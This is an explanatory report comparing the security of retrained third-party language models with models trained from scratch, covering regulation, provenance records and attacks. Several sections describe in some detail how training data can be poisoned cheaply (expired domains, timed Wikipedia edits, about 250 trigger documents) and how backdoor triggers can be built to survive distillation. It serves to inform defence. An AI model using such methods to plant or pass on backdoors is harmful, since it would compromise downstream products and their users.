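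This result covers testers who can't see inside the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction that remains undetectable even to a tester with all the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the correct training procedure on the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers it draws. Telling the tampered model from an honestly trained one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

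The second result is much narrower, applying only to certain simple models in which one layer of random features feeds a trained output layer. The proof doesn't cover the large language models that companies download, so it doesn't establish that they can contain backdoors that nobody with the weights could find. But it does show that, if the cryptographic assumption is correct, no general method is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model from the weights alone.

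Both results concern what a careful attacker could do. They don't make ordinary backdoors harder to find, and the trigger search found 41 of the 47 it was tested on. Other defences also remain possible. A company can control the training process, including its random numbers, instead of trying to verify the finished weights. It can also disrupt a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to an input several times and combining the model's answers, which can break a delicate signature without changing the correct answer much. This suits images better than text, where changing one word may change the correct answer.

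### What a supplier's own tests tell a buyer

The supplier has the training data, the intermediate versions and the staff who built the model, so its tests could fill some of these gaps. A study for the American research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of releasing weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

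Those risks arise because buyers and attackers can change the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds the weights can switch off external filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A test of the unmodified model is therefore weak evidence about the versions people will run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that suppliers test a range of likely modifications, including fine-tuning, merging with other models and compression. It also says that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states.

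A buyer can't rely on a published safety score to predict how safe its own retrained copy will be. Tests run after modifying the model would be more useful, because they would show how easily its safeguards weaken, but suppliers mostly design these tests around deliberate misuse. A company that wants to know how retraining on 5,000 customer-service conversations will affect a model's refusals still has to measure that itself.

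Even a supplier that met all four of RAND's standards might have missed a backdoor that came in with its training data, and a supplier that planted one would be unlikely to report it. Besides scores, a buyer can reasonably ask for the names of the earlier models, the sources of the training data, the version from before assistant training, and access for an independent auditor. The earlier version is particularly useful because the buyer can subtract its weights from those of the final model to examine what the supplier's last stage of training changed.

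## What happens when many products share one original model, and who must fix it?

Companies that retrain the same popular original model may all inherit its undiscovered flaws. Many products can then fail together, though sharing a flaw doesn't make any single product more dangerous.

Suppose companies sell 100 products, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. On average, one product is flawed, whether the flaws arise independently or all come from one original model. The table shows how much the possible outcomes differ between these two cases.

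| | Flaws arise independently | All products inherit the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed products | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no product is flawed | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more are flawed | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are flawed | Practically zero | 1% |

Retraining puts real products somewhere between these extremes. If each retrained product has an even chance of losing the original's flaw, the average number of flawed products falls to 0.5, but there is still a 1% chance that about 50 are flawed. Using more originals has a limited benefit. If half of the products come from one original and half from another, and all of them keep any flaw, the chance that all 100 are flawed drops to 0.01%. But the chance that at least 50 are flawed rises from 1% to 1.99%, because either original could be flawed.

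A company that looks only at its own product sees a 1% risk in every case except the one where retraining may remove the flaw. The difference between the cases matters to a hospital group that buys many of the products, an insurer that covers them, or a government that depends on them.

### The argument against monoculture

Products that share one model are usually compared to fields planted with the same crop, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. They studied firms that rank job candidates, either by themselves or with an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking.

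In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under a standard model of ranking errors.

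| The firm's choice | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Shared algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they average 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would average if each used its own ranking. With a shared list, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name, which is worse on average than the top name on an independent list.

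The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and it arises because the firms compete for the same candidates. Companies that build on one AI model seldom compete in this way, so the theorem doesn't show that sharing a model makes their products less secure. The same incentive problem still applies, because a company may sensibly choose the most popular original model while adding to the risk that many products fail together.

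Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent:

H = P(all systems fail a person) / (P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × …)

For two systems that each fail 1% of people, H is 1 if the failures are independent and 100 if they always coincide. Sharing training data reliably raised H in tests on three datasets, while sharing an original model gave mixed results. Training only a new last layer consistently led to more shared failures than fine-tuning did, which fits the earlier finding that frozen layers pass on their weaknesses.

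*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Bommasani and colleagues' work as support for the idea that shared components cause shared failures. Their experiments on data support this idea, but those on models don't fully support it. They also measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The better evidence on attacks is that altered images and jailbreaks often work on several models built from the same original.

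### Does wider use make a model safer?

A widely used model also gets more scrutiny. Government agencies and security companies have tested Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM because so many people use them, but they would be unlikely to test a model that one insurer trained for itself. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an improvement to a shared component can benefit everyone who uses it.

If wider testing cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of flawed products in the first example would fall from 1 to 0.1. There would still be a 0.1% chance that all 100 failed together, far higher than the chance of even ten independent failures. Whether to share a model therefore depends on how much worse it is for 100 products to fail at once than at different times. The difference may be small for chatbots that summarise complaints, but it could be large for software that controls power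 stations, because no working systems would be left to take over.

The size of the benefit from wider testing is unknown and probably varies with the type of flaw. Thousands of users may quickly notice that a model writes insecure code, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance. Popular models also attract attackers, who can study the public weights as easily as testers can. Finding a flaw protects a retrained product only if somebody then repairs that product.

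### Why a repaired original doesn't repair its descendants

When the maker of an ordinary software component fixes a flaw, customers can usually replace the old file with the new one. This also works for some parts of a downloaded model, such as its chat template or loading code. It doesn't work for weights that a company has retrained, because the original weights no longer exist in them as a separate part.

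If a correction ε changes the original model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + ε, the retrained product still has the weights θ₀ + Δ. The product's owner can repeat the retraining on the repaired original, but must pay for the computing and testing again. The new training may also partly undo the repair, just as fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

A cheaper option is to add the correction directly to the retrained weights. But a model's layers interact, so a correction that works on the original may be less effective or cause damage in a retrained version, as happened with one safety patch on some versions of Llama. A company that used an adapter can attach it to the repaired original, but it has to test the combination because the adapter was trained with the old weights.

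A longer lineage adds work. If Alibaba repaired Qwen, the joint laboratory would have to retrain Snowdon before Thomson Reuters could retrain Thomson from Snowdon. Thomson Reuters could instead start from the repaired Qwen, but it would then have to replace whatever Snowdon's training had contributed. Han and Takahashi explain that a company reusing somebody else's fine-tuned model has to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it, often without knowing how the supplier trained it.

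Many companies would not hear about the repair. Anyone can download an open-weight model without leaving a contact address, and labels naming the original are voluntary. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,765 (22.2%) of the 16,977 models flagged by a scanner named a parent, and 57 of those 3,765 had a parent that was also flagged. The models that named no parent may be originals or may lack a label, so the 419 known derivatives of flagged models are a minimum.

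Reports of a flaw can also fail to reach the maker. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Some weaknesses can't be completely repaired. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, identified 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and concluded that many are only partly patchable, because they come from the data, the design and the aims of training rather than from a particular programming error. Adversarial training, for example, makes a model harder to fool but not impossible to fool. Such weaknesses can persist from one version of a model to the next.

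Alhajjar and colleagues judged that training data presents the greatest overall risk, since poisoned data can create lasting weaknesses that spread to many products. For weaknesses that can't be patched, they recommend monitoring the system and restricting what it can do. A retrainer can take these steps without waiting for the original model's maker. For example, if a flawed model has no access to customers' payment details, an attacker can't use it to steal them.

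### What EU law requires of a retrainer

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that this happens only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk broadly means the potential for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

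The Commission uses the amount of computing as an indication of such a change. A retrainer counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a given model, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original's maker trained it on 15 trillion words, the retrainer would have to use more than 5 trillion to count as a provider. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million words uses one fifty-thousandth of that threshold.

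A retrainer that can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. The full 10²⁵ and 10²³ are the levels above which the Commission generally presumes that a model belongs to each category. The fixed threshold is therefore usually lower than a third of the original's actual figure, so a retrainer that doesn't know that figure can become a provider with less retraining.

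At present, the European Commission expects companies that retrain a model to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" (*General FAQ*). A project like Composer 2, which continued the original model's pretraining, is more likely to come close to that threshold than one that only fine-tunes a model.

A retrainer that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and training data, adopt a copyright policy for that data and publish a summary of the data. If the original model has systemic risk, the retrainer also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse.

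The amount of computing used to retrain a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to the model's security. Brief fine-tuning can weaken refusals or cause emergent misalignment with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission designed its criterion to identify substantially new models, but a retrained model can be much less secure without being substantially new.

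### What the original's maker owes the retrainer

The Act normally requires providers to give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities, limitations and training data. But it exempts many free and open-source models from this duty, unless they pose systemic risk, which removes documentation that retrainers could use to assess what they are inheriting. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

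According to the Commission, a downloadable model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. On that reading, Chinese developers whose recent licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements would have to give their European customers full documentation.

A retrainer should also check whether the original model's maker has clearly excluded the EU market. If so, a company that builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU counts as the model's provider, even if it hasn't retrained the model.

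None of these duties requires the original model's maker to fix other companies' retrained copies. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal would stop the provider from supplying the model, but it wouldn't remove the flaw from copies that companies had already downloaded and retrained.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened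 a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems.

Retrainers may have separate duties if they use a model in a high-risk system, such as a safety component of a regulated product. Most of those rules don't apply yet. The EU agreed in 2026 to delay them until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. As of December 2026, a company that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary product therefore has few duties under the Act that concern the security of the retrained weights.

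### Guidance from security agencies and standards bodies

Official security guidance asks more of retrainers than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries endorsed it, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's National Security Agency.

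Britain also has a voluntary code of practice for AI security. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes how ETSI, a European standards body, built on that code. The resulting standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model, however little computing the adaptation takes. Under this standard, a company that retrains a model and runs it has the duties of both a developer and an operator.

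| | Who counts as responsible | What the original's maker should supply | What the retrainer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Providers, including retrainers that use more than a third of the original's computing | Documentation, with exemptions for many open-source models | Document its changes if it counts as a provider |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Any organisation that develops or deploys AI | A list of components and prompt reports of vulnerabilities | Test and approve each version, and divide responsibilities by contract |
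| ETSI | Anyone who creates, adapts or operates a model | File hashes, data sources and, where possible, patches | Repeat the evaluations and justify any use of a poorly documented model |

ETSI requires developers to supply patches "where possible", which allows for flaws that can't be completely repaired. Developers must have contingency plans for those flaws and tell operators about threats they can't resolve. They should also treat a major update as a new model and test it again. These rules would make a retrainer responsible to its own customers even if the original model's maker did nothing.

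The rules are harder to apply between the original model's developer and the company that retrains it. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers fit open-source models less well. The Australian centre recommends contracts that assign responsibilities, but a company that downloads free weights usually can't negotiate one. The company can negotiate with a firm that hosts or fine-tunes the model for it, and require that firm to report flaws and repeat its work when the original changes.

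The Australian advice also lists fine-tuning among the techniques that can disrupt malicious changes to a model. A retrainer shouldn't rely on fine-tuning for this, because some backdoors survive it.

The United States has no federal law that, like the AI Act, divides these duties between a model's original maker and whoever retrains it. The National Security Agency endorsed the Australian advice, but that doesn't make it binding. Federal measures in this area, such as the ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, mostly concern what the government itself may use. The House chairmen's proposals for a standard record of models' origins are still recommendations. An American company that retrains a model for private customers therefore depends largely on its contracts to settle who must fix a flaw.

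### What signatures and lists of components establish

Much of this guidance relies on hashes, signatures and bills of materials. A file's hash depends on its contents, so changing a single weight changes the hash. A publisher can sign the hash so that anyone with the publisher's public key can check that the file is the one the publisher released.

A signature protects a company from someone who alters the model file after publication. As the Australian centre warns, it doesn't reveal changes made before publication. If a publisher signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature will still be valid. An attacker who uploads a model under a misspelt name can sign it too, so the company also has to know whose key to trust.

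A company needs to check the hash of every file, not just the main weights. As *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out, a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so their hash would still be correct.

Retraining changes the weights, so the original's signature no longer applies. The retrainer has to sign the new files, and comparing the old and new hashes won't show that the models are related. The retrainer can sign a statement identifying the original, but the signature only shows who made the statement, not whether it is true.

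The strongest check would be to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. Reproducible software builds work this way: a developer publishes the components and instructions so that others can make the same file and compare its hash. Repeating the training may be practical for a small adapter if the retrainer shares its data. For a large original model, it would require the training data, the same sequence of calculations and the full cost of pretraining. Even an exact match would show only that the published data and instructions produced the model, because poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model each time.

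A bill of materials can list adapters, datasets and software as well as the original model. It helps a company respond when someone discovers a flaw, though it doesn't make any component safer. In the example of 100 products, a company with an accurate list could look up whether its product came from the flawed original. Without one, it might have to compare fingerprints, which often can't distinguish the true parent from a similar model.

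ETSI wants these records to cover training data too. Developers should record at least where they obtained public data, such as the address of each web page, and when. If researchers later find that someone poisoned a page during a particular week, the developer can check whether it collected the page that week. A retrainer can do this for its own data, but for the data used to train the original model, it depends on what the maker recorded and is willing to share.

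## Is a model trained from scratch safer?

A developer that trains from random weights already has many of the records that a retrainer must request from a supplier. It also avoids two of the main risks of retraining. No outsider has had a chance to plant a backdoor in the starting weights, and attackers can't download a base model and use it to develop adversarial inputs, though they may still be able to build a rough copy from the model's answers.

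Training a model from scratch guarantees only that its starting weights don't come from a third party. Weaknesses can still enter through the data, software, hardware and staff.

### What the developer can trace and rebuild

If a developer's records show that it collected a poisoned web page, the developer can resume training from a checkpoint saved before training reached that page and leave the page out. A retrainer can't do this for the original model's pretraining. Intermediate checkpoints also let the developer compare the weights before and after any stage of pretraining.

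Many developers lose part of this advantage by deleting old checkpoints. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that checkpoints are generally temporary and that developers often keep only the most recent one. A developer that has deleted the earlier ones must start again from random weights and pay for all of pretraining again. Google recommends recording the origin of every dataset, software library and training process so that developers can identify which models an attack affected.

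### Poisoned data from the public web

Pretraining uses more text and images from the web than anyone could check by hand, and attackers can publish there too. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of getting harmful material into well-known datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys them can supply different pictures.

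By buying domains that hosted the pictures, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the pictures in each of ten datasets, and at least 0.79% in the most exposed one. Earlier experiments had shown that poisoning 0.01% of the data could be enough for an attack to work, but the attacker in those experiments could also change the captions, which the buyer of a domain can't do.

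Carlini and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's regular snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before the copy, and the edit would stay in the dataset even if volunteers removed it from the site minutes later. The researchers recommended copying articles in random order or waiting for corrections. For image datasets they recommended publishing a hash of each picture, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. But a hash check also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized.

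Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Larger models were therefore not harder to poison just because they trained on more text. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

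The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled writing. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. A likely reason the required number doesn't grow with model size is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the trigger's link to garbled text.

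The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Developers who retrain a model therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean data to offset a small number of poisoned examples.

The 250 figure applies to a very simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is of little use to most attackers. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further clean pretraining slowly weakened it. Their largest model was also small compared with today's leading ones.

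Later work suggests that backdoors more useful to an attacker need far more documents. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 to plant the file-path backdoor that succeeded in 92.7% of tests. With a trigger made of rare characters, the same number of documents gave a 20.0% success rate in one training run, and 2,500 gave only 1.4%. Such a backdoor would still be hard to detect, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

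An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting any. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for length, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

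0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, 250 surviving documents would take about 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments. The same attacker would need more than 12 million comments to get 500,000 surviving documents. The real numbers would be higher because these figures don't account for comments that websites don't publish or moderators remove.

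Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted opinions, such as a preference for one car maker over another, survive later training. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning raised the share of comparisons in which the planted answer was more likely by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after clean assistant training. In a model with 65 million weights, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The larger model therefore kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. The results may differ because the planted opinions had no trigger, so ordinary assistant training could affect them more directly. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones.

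Unlike a retrainer, a developer that trains from scratch can filter the web data itself. But a small team will often rely on public datasets and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can study these too. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, notes that conventional security measures such as access controls and encryption don't stop data poisoning. These measures keep intruders out, but in this case the developer collects the harmful material itself.

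### Learning from other models

A model trained from random starting weights can still acquire another model's hidden behaviours through distillation. In distillation, the new model (the student) trains on text written by the other model (the teacher) or learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Matching probabilities requires the teacher's numerical outputs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these, but a provider of rented models may withhold them.

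Most ordinary backdoors don't pass from a teacher model to a student trained to imitate it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six backdoored versions of Llama 2 and trained a clean Llama 2 model to match each one's probabilities on ordinary questions. The backdoors worked between 10% and 93% of the time in the teachers, but less than 6% of the time in the students. The triggers were so rare that they hardly ever appeared in the training questions, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoors from.

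An attacker who expects distillation can instead build a trigger from common words that rarely appear together. Each word makes the teacher slightly more likely to give the hidden response, usually without changing what it writes. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities gradually learns these small shifts. De Muri and colleagues achieved success rates of up to about 60% in students this way. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 80% on tasks such as sentiment analysis, but assumed that the attacker knew which dataset and general type of model the student's developer would use.

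*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of learning from a teacher. Its trigger, made of common words, caused the teachers to refuse at least 99% of requests. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present.

| Teacher | Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Matched the teacher's probabilities |
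|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | Same size | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Same size | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

A developer that only buys generated text is therefore much less exposed to this kind of backdoor than one that copies an untrusted teacher's probabilities. Text can still carry other hidden traits. In the same study, teachers trained on exam questions raised some students' exam scores even when the students saw only lists of numbers written by the teachers. However, the study also tested one student with numbers from a teacher that had never seen the questions, and on one of the two exams these numbers produced more than half of the gain.

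Cloud and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests. They fine-tune a student model on those answers and then ask it about cats. The student often acquires the teacher's preference, most consistently when both derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research in which backdoors also passed between models this way.

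A toy model shows why shared starting weights matter. It has one trainable weight, w, and two fixed numbers, a and b, set by its random start. Its tendency to write the number 7 is a × w, and its preference for cats is b × w. The teacher starts with w = 1, a = 1 and b = 2. Training it to prefer cats more strongly raises w to 1.5, which raises its preference for cats from 2 to 3 and, as a side effect, its tendency to write 7 from 1 to 1.5. Two students are then trained to write 7 as often as the teacher, which raises their own w to 1.5.

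| Student | a | b | Liking for cats before | Liking for cats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Independent start | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Both students copy the teacher's numbers perfectly, but only the first acquires the teacher's preference for cats. In the second, the weight that controls the numbers affects that preference differently.

A similar argument works approximately for models with many weights. Let Δ_T be the teacher's update, and let the table J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student has the teacher's starting weights, their outputs differ by about JΔ_T. A small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η sets the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two updates entry by entry and adding the results gives

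Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's update, whatever the training examples are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Shared starting weights make transfer much stronger, but they aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia language models, which let them vary the random starting weights and the order of pretraining data separately. They fine-tuned student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. They counted a transfer as clear if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group.

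| What the teacher and student shared | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These results favour training from scratch. A company that retrains a Qwen model on text written by another version of Qwen is closer to the top row, while a developer that starts from its own random weights is closer to the bottom row. The advantage was smaller in a second family of models, OLMo, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models that differed in both starting weights and pretraining data.

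The advantage also depends on how the student learns. Tang and colleagues found that when students were trained to match their teachers' probabilities, all of them picked up the teachers' preferences, and shared starting weights did not consistently help the attacker. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. A developer that wants the full benefit of independent weights should therefore avoid training its model to match an untrusted model's probabilities.

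These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in small models, and all the students had some pretraining before they learned from a teacher. Students that had completed only 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing when trained to match a teacher's probabilities, but students at 4,000 steps did acquire the preference. Starting from random weights may therefore offer some protection, but only at the very beginning of training.

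### Software, rented machines and insiders

Retraining a model and training one from scratch both depend on shared software libraries, but training from scratch usually requires more software, including programs that collect web pages, filter them and divide the work among many machines. These machines have to exchange data over a network, and Google warns that malicious model code could use the same networking functions to send out training data or passwords.

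A company that can't afford to buy enough processors for pretraining has to rent them. Anyone who gains control of the rented machines during training could alter the data or the weights. Google describes an attack on a training platform that puts a backdoor into every model trained there. Retrainers that rent machines face this risk too, but usually for less time, because fine-tuning is typically much faster than pretraining.

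An employee who prepares the data could bypass the web filters by adding 250 poisoned documents directly, or could mislabel examples on purpose. Access controls help against insiders, though not against poisoned web pages. A company can require a second person to approve changes to the data, and Google recommends giving each training job access only to the data it needs. But training from scratch gives an insider more stages to interfere with, and a small team has fewer people to check each other's work.

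The team also has to create all the safeguards itself and test them without the outside scrutiny that a popular third-party model attracts. It is hard to say how many more flaws a small team would miss as a result, but it would be doing work that a large developer's specialists normally do.

### The two routes side by side

| Type of risk | Retrained third-party model | Model trained from scratch |
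|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Attackers can practise on a public original, though its robustness may carry over | Attackers have no exact practice copy, but the model may be less robust |
| Backdoor planted by an outside maker | Possible, and testing can't rule it out | Absent from the starting weights |
| Poisoned web data | Inherited with the original | Possible, but the developer can filter and trace the data |
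| Traits from other models | Inherited, or added during retraining | Possible through distillation, but weaker through text alone |
| Files and software | Downloaded model files, plus training software | No downloaded weights, but more training software |
| Insiders and rented machines | Exposure during retraining, on top of the original maker's own | Exposure throughout training |
| Training mistakes | Retraining can weaken existing safeguards | The team has to build every safeguard |
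| Shared failures | A flaw may affect many products at once | Less likely to affect other companies' products |
| Repair | Depends partly on the original's maker | The developer can rebuild if it has the records and the money |

The table doesn't give an overall winner, because the risks differ in likelihood and in the harm they can do.

### A bank's document assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers its employees' questions about contracts and loan files, and is choosing between retraining an open-weight model and training its own. The figures in the next table are expected security incidents per year, so 0.10 means one every ten years on average. All of them are assumptions for illustration.

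| Cause of the incident | Retrained (assumed) | From scratch (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses, such as jailbreaks | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Backdoor | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Malicious or faulty files and software | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Retraining error | 0.05 | None |
| Weak testing by a small team | None | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.162 | 0.202 |

The retrained model has the higher figure for known weaknesses because attackers can practise on the original model. The backdoor figures are equal because I assumed that the bank's greater exposure to insiders when training from scratch cancels out the risk of a malicious supplier. Training from scratch has the higher figure for files and software because it uses more training software.

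On these assumptions, the retrained model is safer, with an incident about every six years instead of every five. But if better testing halves the last cause from 0.10 to 0.05, the total for training from scratch falls to 0.152 and that route becomes safer. The two routes are equally safe when the last cause is 0.06. The answer depends on how well the bank's own team can test a model, which is one of the hardest things to estimate.

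Counting incidents also treats a minor leak and a disaster as equally bad. Suppose a backdoor does 50 times as much harm as any other incident, and the bank distrusts the original model's maker enough to double its estimate of backdoor incidents in the retrained model to 0.004 a year. If an ordinary incident counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.16 + 50 × 0.004 = 0.36 units a year for the retrained model and 0.20 + 50 × 0.002 = 0.30 for the model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch then has the lower expected harm, even with the original figure for weak testing.

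The comparison also assumes that both assistants are equally good at the job. A bank with an ordinary budget would probably get a much less capable language model by training from scratch. If it retrained a third-party model instead, it could spend some of the savings on testing and on restricting what the assistant can do, which would limit the harm from most of the causes in the table.

### A small classifier

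The case for training from scratch is much stronger for a small model that does one thing. Google notes that developers often train small models from scratch. Suppose the same bank wants to sort scanned documents into ten types and has hundreds of thousands of examples that its employees have labelled. The bank's model needs no web data or text from other models, so the bank can know where every example came from.

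The classifier can only choose one of ten labels, so it can't leak a customer's details in a reply or write malicious code. The bank can test it on thousands of documents it kept out of the training data. If someone later finds wrong labels, the bank can correct them and train the model again at little cost.

Even if the bank trained its model from scratch, an employee could still mislabel documents on purpose, someone might alter a document to get it misclassified, and the bank would still depend on shared software. In some of Zhang and colleagues' digit tests, models trained from scratch were more vulnerable to direct attacks than fine-tuned ones, so the bank should keep the weights private and consider adversarial training. With only a few dozen examples of each document type, a retrained image model would probably be far more accurate than one trained from scratch, and the bank would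 have to weigh that accuracy against the risk of using weights from a stranger.
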